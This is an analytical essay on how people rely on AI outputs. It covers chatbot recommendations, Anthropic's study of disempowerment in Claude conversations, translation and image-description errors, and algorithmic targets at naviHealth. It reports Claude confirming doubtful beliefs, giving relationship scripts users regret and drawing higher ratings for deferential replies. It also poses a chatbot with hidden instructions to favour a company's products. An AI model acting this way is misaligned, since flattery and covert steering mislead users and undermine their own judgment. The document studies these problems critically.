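Confidence is harder to interpret when nobody can establish the correct answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to take a job in Leeds or one in Bristol, and it recommends Leeds with 85% confidence. There is no record of similar cases to calibrate that number against. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose instead examining how stable such a recommendation is.

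Their procedure has four levels. A program first repeats the question to check whether the model gives the same recommendation each time. It then changes details that should not matter, such as whether Bristol or Leeds is named first. Next it makes the situation more specific, perhaps by adding that the man has a child starting school, and finally it asks about related situations. A recommendation that changes at either of the first two levels gets no support, and one that first changes at the third gets conditional support. Support increases with each level passed, up to strong support for a recommendation that never changes.

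Vardi and Sedoc tested this on 100 two-option choices across 22 topics. Recommendations tended to have stronger support where independent people agreed with one another. The association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six. The strength of support also added information beyond the confidence the models expressed in words.

A user can carry out the first two steps in a couple of minutes. If the chatbot prefers Leeds when Leeds comes first and Bristol when Bristol comes first, she learns that the order of the options affects its answer. But a stable answer can still be unsound, as Vardi and Sedoc recognise. A chatbot with hidden instructions to favour one company's products would recommend them however she worded the question, and might pass every test. Gulati and Oliver consider this a realistic worry, and compare chatbots to highly skilled salespeople whose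 objectives come from the organisation that deploys them.

### Do users check?

In Pyae's survey of 153 people, mostly students and mostly daily chatbot users, 67% agreed that they double-check what chatbots tell them before acting on it, and 10.5% disagreed. Respondents most often reported checking facts (68%) and numbers (52%).

Lack and colleagues, by contrast, cite a finding that less than 1% of searchers click a link to check one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. This need not conflict with Pyae's figure. A searcher who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to open a source, and a student who doubts a chatbot's claim may check her textbook instead. Pyae's respondents also came from online technology communities and described their own habits, and people tend to overstate their good habits.

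Pyae found no detectable link between how much people trusted chatbots and how often they reported checking them (a correlation of 0.01). Excluding five people who had given the same response to every item changed the correlation to −0.12, and the data were compatible with values from −0.28 to 0.04. People who trust chatbots more may therefore still check them modestly less often. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to copy its mistakes. Those experiments measured what people did with particular answers, whereas Pyae asked about a general habit, using one survey item for trust and another for checking.

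### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of deference in everyday chatbot use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and academic colleagues. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. One model filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest.

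The study is about disempowerment, which overlaps with deference but is not the same. Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A woman who asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship, and sends it word for word, has deferred to Claude, but she has not been disempowered if the message expresses what she wanted to convey. According to Anthropic, the researchers could not directly confirm harm because they saw only snapshots of people's interactions. They instead measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely.

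They looked for three kinds of distortion potential. Reality distortion potential arises when Claude confirms false or doubtful beliefs, value judgment distortion potential when a user leaves moral verdicts to it, and action distortion potential when a user hands over decisions that depend on her values. They also rated four circumstances that might make distortion worse. One of these, authority projection, is the closest to deference as an attitude. A mild case might include the remark "you're the expert on this", a moderate one "you know better than me", and a severe one "I submit to your wisdom completely".

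Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion potential was the most common of the three kinds at the severe level, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The technology news site The Decoder gives the rate of authority projection as one in 3,900. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

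The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. In the conversations about relationships, users would ask what to say, receive a complete script and reply "perfect". Some later reported that they had sent the message and regretted it. The researchers found such signs that a user's actions had actually been distorted in 0.018% of conversations.

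All these rates depend on how accurately a language model rated the conversations. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". False positives also matter a great deal because severe cases are so rare. The 0.076% of conversations rated as having severe reality distortion potential amounts to 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly marked one in 2,000 of the conversations that were not severe, those errors would account for about 750 of the 1,140.

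The results for authority projection include a clear example of such mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 of these conversations by the role that users gave Claude, the most common role was an expert or mentor. In the next most common group, users put themselves in charge and demanded that Claude address them as "Master". The rating model had flagged these conversations for their language of authority, even though the users were claiming authority over Claude rather than granting it. The study probably also missed some cases, since the initial filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

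### What logs can't show about belief

Even perfect ratings would cover only what people typed. Suppose two women ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, and both close the window after reading the reply. One follows the advice, while the other calls a pharmacist because she doesn't trust it, but their logs are identical. A third woman types "thanks, you know best" out of politeness and then ignores the advice, and her log looks the most deferential of the three.

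Clicks are also ambiguous evidence of whether readers trust a summary. A reader may open a source because she suspects the summary is wrong or because she wants to read more. A reader who opens nothing may believe the summary or may have given up on it.

Sharma and colleagues could also analyse only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a user later regretted sending a message. For this reason, they regard their figures for actual distortion as a probable lower bound. Logs also rarely show what other options a user had, such as a doctor to ask.

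### Users' ratings and developers' aims

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. These ratings therefore give developers no obvious reason to discourage deferential conversations.

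When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, people who appeared to have acted against their own values gave fewer thumbs up than average, often after expressing regret. But people who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more than average, presumably because they did not know it was false.

These data include only people who chose to leave a rating, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. The data also do not show how the same people would have rated a less obliging reply. The result still agrees with the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

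Ratings matter because developers use human preferences in training. They commonly build a preference model, which predicts which of several responses people would prefer, and reward the chatbot for responses that score well. Developers also write documents that set out how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's model specification and Anthropic's constitution, and generate training material from them. These documents are evidence of what a company wants its model to do, but finding out what the model does requires measuring its behaviour.

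Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses would steer Claude away from disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies among those selected did not change substantially as the number of replies to choose from increased. It would have fallen if the preference model had penalised disempowerment.

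The researchers used artificial prompts chosen for their difficulty, so the test does not show how often Claude gives such replies in ordinary use. The results also depend on what counts as disempowering. If a user asks whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding, a direct verdict counts, while a refusal or a question about her values does not. Some users will want the verdict and be capable of disagreeing with it.

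A chatbot that declines to decide for a user can also leave her with no one to ask for help. In conversations showing moderate or severe dependence on Claude, most users had some other support, but about a quarter appeared to have lost or rejected theirs. A reply that leaves the decision to them would be of little use unless it also named a person or service that could help.

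## Translations and image descriptions their users cannot check

Suppose a patient who reads only Chinese leaves an American hospital with a machine translation of her doctor's instructions. The doctor wrote that she should avoid aspirin, but the translation recommends it. Rereading it won't help her find the mistake, because the Chinese sentence makes sense. Her doctor can't find it either unless he reads Chinese. A blind man has much the same problem if his phone misreads the label on a bottle of 200 mg tablets as "100 mg".

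Many of the people in the earlier experiments, such as the Greek teachers, could have caught errors by paying more attention. The patient and the blind man could be careful and suspicious and still miss the error. Their catch rate in the clerk's formula is close to zero, so checking wastes effort no matter how likely or serious an error is. They need either a person who has the missing ability or a way to turn the output into a form they can judge themselves.

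### A Spanish message in a museum

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied lay users of machine translation, recruiting 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation, rated each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. After each choice, they learned whether it was right.

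The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. Some visitors saw awkward English, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one. Others saw a changed meaning, which pointed some of them to the wrong picture. In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of the decorated floor she had been standing on.

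Visitors who knew Spanish well detected every type of error, and the errors did not make them less accurate at choosing pictures. Those with some Spanish noticed the awkward English but not the changes in meaning. Visitors with no Spanish showed no sign of noticing any of the errors, even the awkward English, which other English speakers had spotted when the researchers tested the materials. Perhaps they assumed that the original was odd too. However, only 63 visitors had no Spanish, and they were divided among three types of error, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in their ratings.

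Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who did not know Spanish relied on the translations because they could not assess them and had no alternative, not because they felt sure the translations were right. The confidence results fit this, since people who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices. However, the lack of an alternative was partly a result of the design, because everyone had to choose a picture.

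People who had lost points to a misleading translation were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but the comparison helped only those who knew Spanish well. Feedback could show people that a translation had misled them, but it could not teach them to recognise other bad translations.

### Doctors and discharge instructions in Chinese

Unlike the museum visitors, who could read only the translation, a doctor who writes instructions in English can read only the original. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues tested two aids for such doctors in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023).

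One was quality estimation, in which software predicts how good a translation is without a correct version for comparison. A model trained on people's ratings of other translations uses the English sentence to score its Chinese translation between −1 and 1. Because a score means little to a doctor, the researchers asked a bilingual physician to judge 125 other sentences and used the results to divide the scale into three bands. The doctors in the experiment saw only each band's label, which described the meaning as consistent with the original, mostly retained or only partly preserved.

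The other aid was back-translation. Google Translate turned the Chinese back into English, and the doctor compared the result with what she had written. A difference shows that at least one of the translations was wrong. The method can raise a false alarm if only the translation back into English was wrong, and it can miss a real error if the second translation happens to undo it.

The 65 doctors in the experiment did not know Chinese. They judged translations of 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge instructions, which the researchers had chosen partly because they were hard to translate. Three bilingual physicians had found 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Each doctor first decided, without help, whether to give each translation to a patient, and then decided again with either the quality labels (30 doctors) or the back-translations (35).

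Mehandru and colleagues scored the decisions by adding a doctor's confidence when she was right and subtracting it when she was wrong. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The results for individual sentences were very different.

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality label |
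|---|---|---|---|
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Take two antibiotics for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| Resume two epilepsy drugs, with a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was much better than the quality labels at exposing dangerous errors, though neither aid helped much with the sentence about painkillers. The labels did better overall because they helped doctors recognise adequate translations. A clumsy back-translation may have made doctors doubt a good Chinese translation.

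The labels also show why quality estimation missed so much. The model had learned to predict general quality, but the doctors needed to know whether a translation could lead to a patient being harmed. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, two had the best label. Both of the high-risk translations had the middle label, which meant that the translation kept most of the meaning. That label could be accurate and still mislead a doctor, because a sentence about antibiotics can keep most of its meaning and lose the dose.

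Doctors rated how confident they would be using each aid at work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Quality estimation averaged 2.6 and back-translation 1.6, although quality estimation caught fewer of the dangerous errors. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two.

### Comparing answers instead of sentences

In a later experiment, reported in *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) made back-translations easier to use. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translated COVID-19 guidance was good enough to give to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe to share. Participants decided once without help and once with one of four aids.

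The most successful aid was a table of questions and answers. A language model wrote questions about the English original, then answered them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. The table showed mismatched answers, such as "ten days" and "ten hours" of isolation, in a different colour from matching ones. People made correct decisions 76.5% of the time with this table and 71.6% with a plain back-translation, though the difference was not statistically significant.

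Accuracy was 69.3% with a language model's written assessment of the translation and 64.7% with highlights that marked suspected errors. The highlights, which appeared on Spanish text that people could not read, were the only aid that did not clearly improve on unaided decisions. The written assessments were easy to read, but they led people to abandon a correct decision in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for the table and the back-translation. People rated these three aids equally helpful.

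Like back-translation, the table misses errors that disappear when the text is translated back into English, because they can't produce a mismatch. Both aids also require someone who can read the original. As Ki and colleagues acknowledge, back-translation would not suit the neighbour, who would get a second text in a language she doesn't know.

### A pronoun in an asylum claim

An asylum seeker may be unable to read the translation of her own statement, and the judge may be unable to read the original. The AI Incident Database includes the case of a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan whose claim was denied by a US court because her written application did not match her interviews. In the interviews, she said she went through a particular event alone, but the application seemed to mention other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator working with her in 2020, reviewed the documents and found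 that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

The judge noticed that something was wrong, but in English a mistranslated pronoun looks the same as a change in the story, and the refugee bore the consequences. To find the explanation, she needed someone who could read both languages and had access to the papers, and she found it only after the court had refused her. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 532* describes the tool's role as alleged, and the account depends largely on a translator whose organisation supplies human translators.

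Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes another case. A survivor of domestic violence had described abuse by "mi jefe", a colloquial Spanish expression for one's father. AI translated it as "my boss", and US authorities at first denied asylum. The survivor won the case after human translators intervened. Translating the English back into Spanish would probably not have helped, because "my boss" becomes "mi jefe". The survivor would have seen their original words and had no reason to object.

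The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) also reports incorrect time frames and names translated as months of the year. Some of these errors may be easier to catch than a wrong pronoun, because a person who reads no English can still compare the numerals in a date with those in her own papers.

ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* reports that a US immigration manual instructed officers to translate refugees' foreign-language social media posts with free online services. A refugee who never sees the translation cannot challenge or correct it.

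### Captions that did not fit

Blind people face the same difficulty with pictures. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) studied it well before chatbots could describe photographs, in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, presented at the 2017 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They watched six blind people go through 14 tweets with automatic captions, four of which were completely wrong. They had told the participants beforehand that captions could be wrong and that some would include how confident the software was.

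In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote about proving wrong those who say "our best days are behind us", with a photograph of herself walking on stage. The caption described, with low confidence, a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of this by imagining an older man on the skateboard. Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people and showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but its caption mentioned a person with a tennis racquet. A participant supposed that this was a female tennis player who might be gay.

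Like the users of the random mood meter, these people found explanations for output that didn't fit, but they had less to check it against. A blind reader can check an image description only against the text around the picture, and tweets often come with unexpected images. One participant said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference." The woman who imagined the older skateboarder said she normally checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, but admitted she would probably have shared this one.

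MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether wording could make people more sceptical. In an online experiment, 100 blind and visually impaired people rated captions for ten tweets. Some read captions that stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others read ones that stressed the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). For captions that did not fit the tweet, trust averaged 1.8 on a three-point scale when the wording stressed error and 2.0 when it stressed success. The wording made no difference to trust in captions that did fit.

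This pattern is useful because people became more doubtful only where they had another reason for doubt. But the effect is small, and the analysis seems to have treated several ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. As with hedged wording in chatbots, the warning is also only as reliable as the software's confidence score. The software gave 98% confidence to a caption about a horse on a green field when the picture showed an alligator on a golf course. The tweet, which mentioned a "massive gator", was a better guide to the picture.

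### Two weeks with a describing app

Automatic descriptions have improved greatly since then. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that ran on GPT-4o. For two weeks in late 2024, the participants used it to photograph whatever they liked, hear a one-sentence description and ask questions about the picture. The researchers later compared the answers with the photographs.

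About 92% of the initial descriptions contained no false information. In an earlier study by the same team, which used an older kind of captioning software, only 32% of descriptions were fully accurate. The app's answers to questions were much less reliable. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, and the app answered 468 of them. About one in four of those answers (122) contained something false. The app had the most trouble reading text, and it got cooking times and medicine doses wrong, for example by confusing 100 mg with 200 mg.

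A user who has heard many accurate descriptions from the app has good reason to trust the next one, but less reason to trust its reading of a label. She also could not assume that a photograph was too poor when the app declined to read text, since it usually declined because the content seemed sensitive. When text was illegible, it still gave confident-sounding answers.

The study did not count how many errors went unnoticed, but the trust ratings give some idea. Participants gave trust ratings in 446 diary entries, averaging 3.76 out of 5, and chose one of the two lowest ratings only 26 times. These low ratings typically came after someone discovered an error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, and the app said there was none, but a friend nearby could see it. There were 122 false answers and only 26 low ratings, so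 participants probably missed many errors. The comparison is rough because one entry could contain several answers and some entries had no rating. A user might also have noticed a small mistake and still trusted the rest of the answer.

All 20 participants already used such apps, so inexperience doesn't explain their trust. The researchers had also advised them not to make critical decisions based only on the AI. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but if the remaining ones are no easier to notice, users will have even less reason to suspect them.

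### Touch, another photograph and a second app

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that blind people check descriptions by using other senses, retaking a photograph from another angle or against another background, and running the same picture through several apps. Some ask a sighted person. The paper builds on these habits by showing users how descriptions of the same picture differ. If a description changes when only the angle has changed, a user has some reason to doubt it, even though she can't see which version is right.

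Asking the same app again is a weaker check, because the app may repeat its mistake. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, people often asked the app to confirm something specific, such as whether they were wearing a mask properly. It answered 68.3% of these questions correctly.

A second app helps more if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two apps each misread one label in five, and a woman wants to know whether a bottle contains 100 mg or 200 mg tablets. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is

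4 ÷ (64 + 4) ≈ 6%

But both apps may struggle with the same curved bottle or blurred photograph. If both are wrong 12% of the time, both are right 72% of the time, and the chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises to

12 ÷ (72 + 12) ≈ 14%

When the apps disagree, she knows one is wrong but not which. She then needs someone else to read the label, and calling a pharmacist may settle the matter faster than trying a third app.

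Checking an object by touch avoids shared errors because it doesn't depend on the photograph. A person can tell a tin from a carton this way, but not a tin of peaches from a tin of soup. Touch can also help people question a description. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a study of ImageExplorer, a system that lets people explore a picture's contents by touch in several layers. Blind participants were more sceptical of the AI's errors when they used the system than when they read captions. The paper still describes errors as difficult to detect without sight, whatever strategies people use.

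An indicator works only if the user can perceive it and has something to compare it with. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced an AI, are useless to a blind person, and highlights on Spanish text are little use to someone who reads only English. Back-translations and question tables give the writer of a text two versions to compare in her own language. The reader of a translation has fewer options. She could understand a quality label in her own language, but the labels in the doctors' experiment missed some dangerous errors, so for anything important she may need a person who knows both languages.

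### An imperfect tool or none

Users don't always have someone who can check the output, and without the tool they may have no translation or description at all. MacLeod and colleagues note that pictures on social media often have no human-written description, and that asking a sighted person can be slow or burdensome. Asking for help can also mean giving up privacy. A participant in the diary study had the app read a letter containing details of his salary, which he might not have wanted to show to a neighbour. Another asked about the buttons above his aeroplane seat, and the answer, though inaccurate, helped him begin to work out the layout.

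MacLeod and colleagues asked people whether they preferred more information that might be wrong or less information that was reliable. One man still wanted more after learning how wrong the captions could be, because he could decide for himself whether to trust them. That choice makes sense for someone who reads tweets for interest. The woman who checked with her daughter preferred less but reliable information, which makes sense for someone who might share tweets under her own name.

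The choice is harder for a hospital. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 2% of machine-translated sentences in Spanish discharge instructions and 8% in Chinese ones carried a risk of clinically significant harm. If errors occur independently, the chance that a leaflet of ten Chinese sentences contains at least one such error is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

In Spanish, the share of affected leaflets is about 18%, though it would be smaller if errors cluster in difficult leaflets, as they may. These are high risks for a document that a patient will follow at home. But a patient with only an English leaflet has to rely on her memory of what an interpreter told her. A doctor could use back-translation to find suspicious sentences and ask an interpreter to check those first, though some harmful errors would still get through.

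Whether it is reasonable to rely on an unchecked output depends on what else the user could do and how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a blind man has two identical tins, one of soup and one of peaches, and an app that reads labels correctly four times out of five. He should use the app, because guessing would be right only half the time and at worst he opens the wrong tin. If he has two bottles of tablets instead, the app is still better than guessing, but he should ring the pharmacy because taking the wrong tablets could hurt him.

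## Employees under pressure to follow the algorithm

An employee who doubts an output may be less free to act on her doubt than the blind man with two bottles of tablets, who can ring a pharmacy without anyone holding it against him. This is so even if she can see what is wrong with the output. Her employer may allow her to depart from it but count departures against her in her performance review. The decision is then still formally hers, but she risks her pay or her job if she rejects the output.

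Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, an American health news site, described pressure on employees to follow an algorithm at naviHealth, a company that manages care for health insurers. Their 2023 series, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, draws on internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group, which owns naviHealth, denies the central claim, and no court has yet ruled on it.

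### What nH Predict predicts

NaviHealth works mainly for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. It manages post-acute care, such as a nursing home stay after a stroke or hip operation, and shorter stays save the insurer money.

Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how many hours of therapy a patient will need and when he will be ready to leave. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, and answers questions such as how much trouble he has eating with a spoon. The program makes its estimates by comparing him with similar people in a database of 6 million patients.

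The algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care.

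Even an accurate average can be wrong for a particular patient, since some patients in a group that averaged 17 days will have stayed much longer. Past stays also reflect more than medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A program trained on their stays will predict short stays for similar patients. NaviHealth had published no study of how accurate its predictions were. Several former employees nevertheless found the tool helpful for understanding a patient's likely needs, and objected only to how managers used it.

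### Targets of 3% and 1%

According to the internal documents, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023, it tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so if the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays could last about 101 days.

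One case manager had 27 patients. If the tool projected 17 days for each, the total would be

27 × 17 = 459 days

The 3% target would then allow about 14 extra days across all 27 patients, and the 1% target fewer than 5. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient who the tool predicted would leave after 13.2 days, but who had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. That patient alone would have used up the allowance under either target.

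A case manager could offset a long stay with short ones. The 2023 target included patients who soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. If these stays counted like any other, a patient who returned to hospital after 3 days instead of the projected 17 gave the case manager 14 days to use for other patients. Case managers therefore had some room to meet a patient's individual needs, but how much depended partly on what happened to their other patients.

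Former employees told STAT that missing the length-of-stay target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included this target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case does not show whether missing the target alone would have led to dismissal. Other former staff said that if they repeatedly asked for longer stays, managers questioned whether they needed retraining.

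Case managers risked their jobs by asking for more time, while patients bore most of the loss from leaving too early, so a case manager who considered only her own position would rarely ask. The people STAT interviewed did consider their patients, and described having to choose between their job performance and their conscience.

### Who made the decision

UnitedHealth told STAT that claims naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care are false". It said medical directors, who are doctors, make every decision to refuse payment and apply Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesman described the predictions as "estimates only" in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. The company said the 1% target was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients or judge anyone by it alone.

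Much of this is compatible with the former employees' account. Case managers agreed that a doctor had the final say, but they assembled the records, ran nH Predict, and decided whether to press for more care or recommend a denial. If a case manager kept quiet to meet her target, the doctor would have less reason to question the projected date, so a target that applied only to case managers could still affect the doctor's decision.

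Some case managers spoke up and said that doctors turned down most of their requests. When staff complained about one doctor who kept overruling them, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company did not know of this complaint and that it trains doctors to read the whole file. Doctors who just confirm a prediction may be showing automation bias, or they may have too many files to read. In either case, a doctor's signature on the denial does not show that the doctor assessed the patient independently.

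A training document also made it harder to justify departing from the algorithm's projection. If a nurse at the nursing home argued that a patient could not safely leave, case managers were to point out that the projection was based on similar patients across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair if the nurse has time to answer it and the answer can change the decision.

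Patients could appeal to an outside contractor, but a successful appeal might gain them only a few days. Gloria Bent won two appeals on behalf of her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost the third within days of winning the second. A former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. The company said it issues repeated denials for several reasons, such as when a problem that had kept the patient from going home has been resolved.

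Appeals could also count against staff. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that hers were "high" and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing. That gave case managers a reason to discourage appeals that might have shown a prediction was wrong.

### Denial rates and the Senate report

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, initially denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. That was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. Over the same period, the denial rate for skilled nursing homes rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, while the rate for all types of care hardly changed.

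These figures come from the company's own data, but they don't show that nH Predict caused the rise. They count requests to admit a patient, while the targets in STAT's documents concerned how long patients stayed after admission. UnitedHealthcare also made other changes during these years, and told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. STAT's sources dispute this and say naviHealth used the tool to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

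The Senate subcommittee relied on STAT for its account of pressure on employees, so its report does not independently confirm that account. The subcommittee argues that informal pressure is unlikely to appear in computer code or official messages. If true, this would explain why such evidence might be missing, but it would not show that employees were pressured. STAT's documents are stronger evidence because they contain the target in writing.

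### The lawsuit in 2026

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance contracts. A judge allowed some of the claims to proceed on 13 February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, but held that federal law ruled out several others. The surviving claims depend on the insurer's documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

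The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires the companies to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code or data. The companies must also produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who make recommendations about post-acute care. The order expressly leaves open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It cites the rise in denials from the Senate report only to explain why certain documents are relevant.

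The case was still at this stage in autumn 2026. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether they could sue on behalf of other patients as a class. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over rates filed with a regulator. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September allowed the new defence and moved the plaintiffs' expert deadline to 14 October.

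### Profiles of the unemployed in Poland

Staff may leave an algorithm's outputs unchanged even without a numerical target. In 2014, the Polish government introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a set of questions. The profile determined what help a job centre could offer, and people in the third profile could get the least.

Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the scheme. Reported reasons included heavy workloads and fear of having to justify a change to a superior. Some clerks also assumed the calculation was objective.

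A clerk who assumes the program is objective is applying the machine heuristic, and better information about the program's errors might weaken that assumption. It would not shorten her queue or spare her an awkward conversation with her manager. Having to justify a correction in writing is a much smaller threat than dismissal, but it may be enough to deter her if she gains nothing from correcting the program and the unemployed person bears the loss from its error.

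Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, because a ministerial regulation contained rules that parliament should have set by statute. The government abolished profiling the following year. The ruling did not depend on whether the profiles were accurate or whether clerks were free to change them.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Employees at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, went against a tool's recommendations much more often. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, the tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If it scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or higher, it labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

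A fault then made the program miscalculate some scores, which created a rare chance to study how professionals respond to wrong outputs in real work. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the correct and the displayed versions.

Workers chose to investigate 66% of the cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those that had the label only because of an error. They also compensated for some scores that were too low. When the program displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations of these underscored cases led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations, which suggests that the workers had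 good reasons for their choices.

The employees did take the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. But they missed some errors. They still investigated more than half of the cases with a wrong mandatory label, and scores that were too high made little visible difference below the top of the scale. They probably did not know that the program was faulty, and may simply have heard something in the call that pointed to more or less danger than the score implied.

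### Which working conditions might matter

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit several features of the job. The workers heard the call and had the access and time to look up the county's records, which still held the correct information when the program miscalculated its inputs. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The county did not expect them to follow the score every time, since it was only one of the things they had to consider.

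NaviHealth's case managers had some of the same advantages. They could read medical notes and speak to patients, and the former case managers STAT interviewed were experienced therapists. Lack of time is therefore a more plausible explanation for why they followed the projections than lack of knowledge. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 in one recent week and said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

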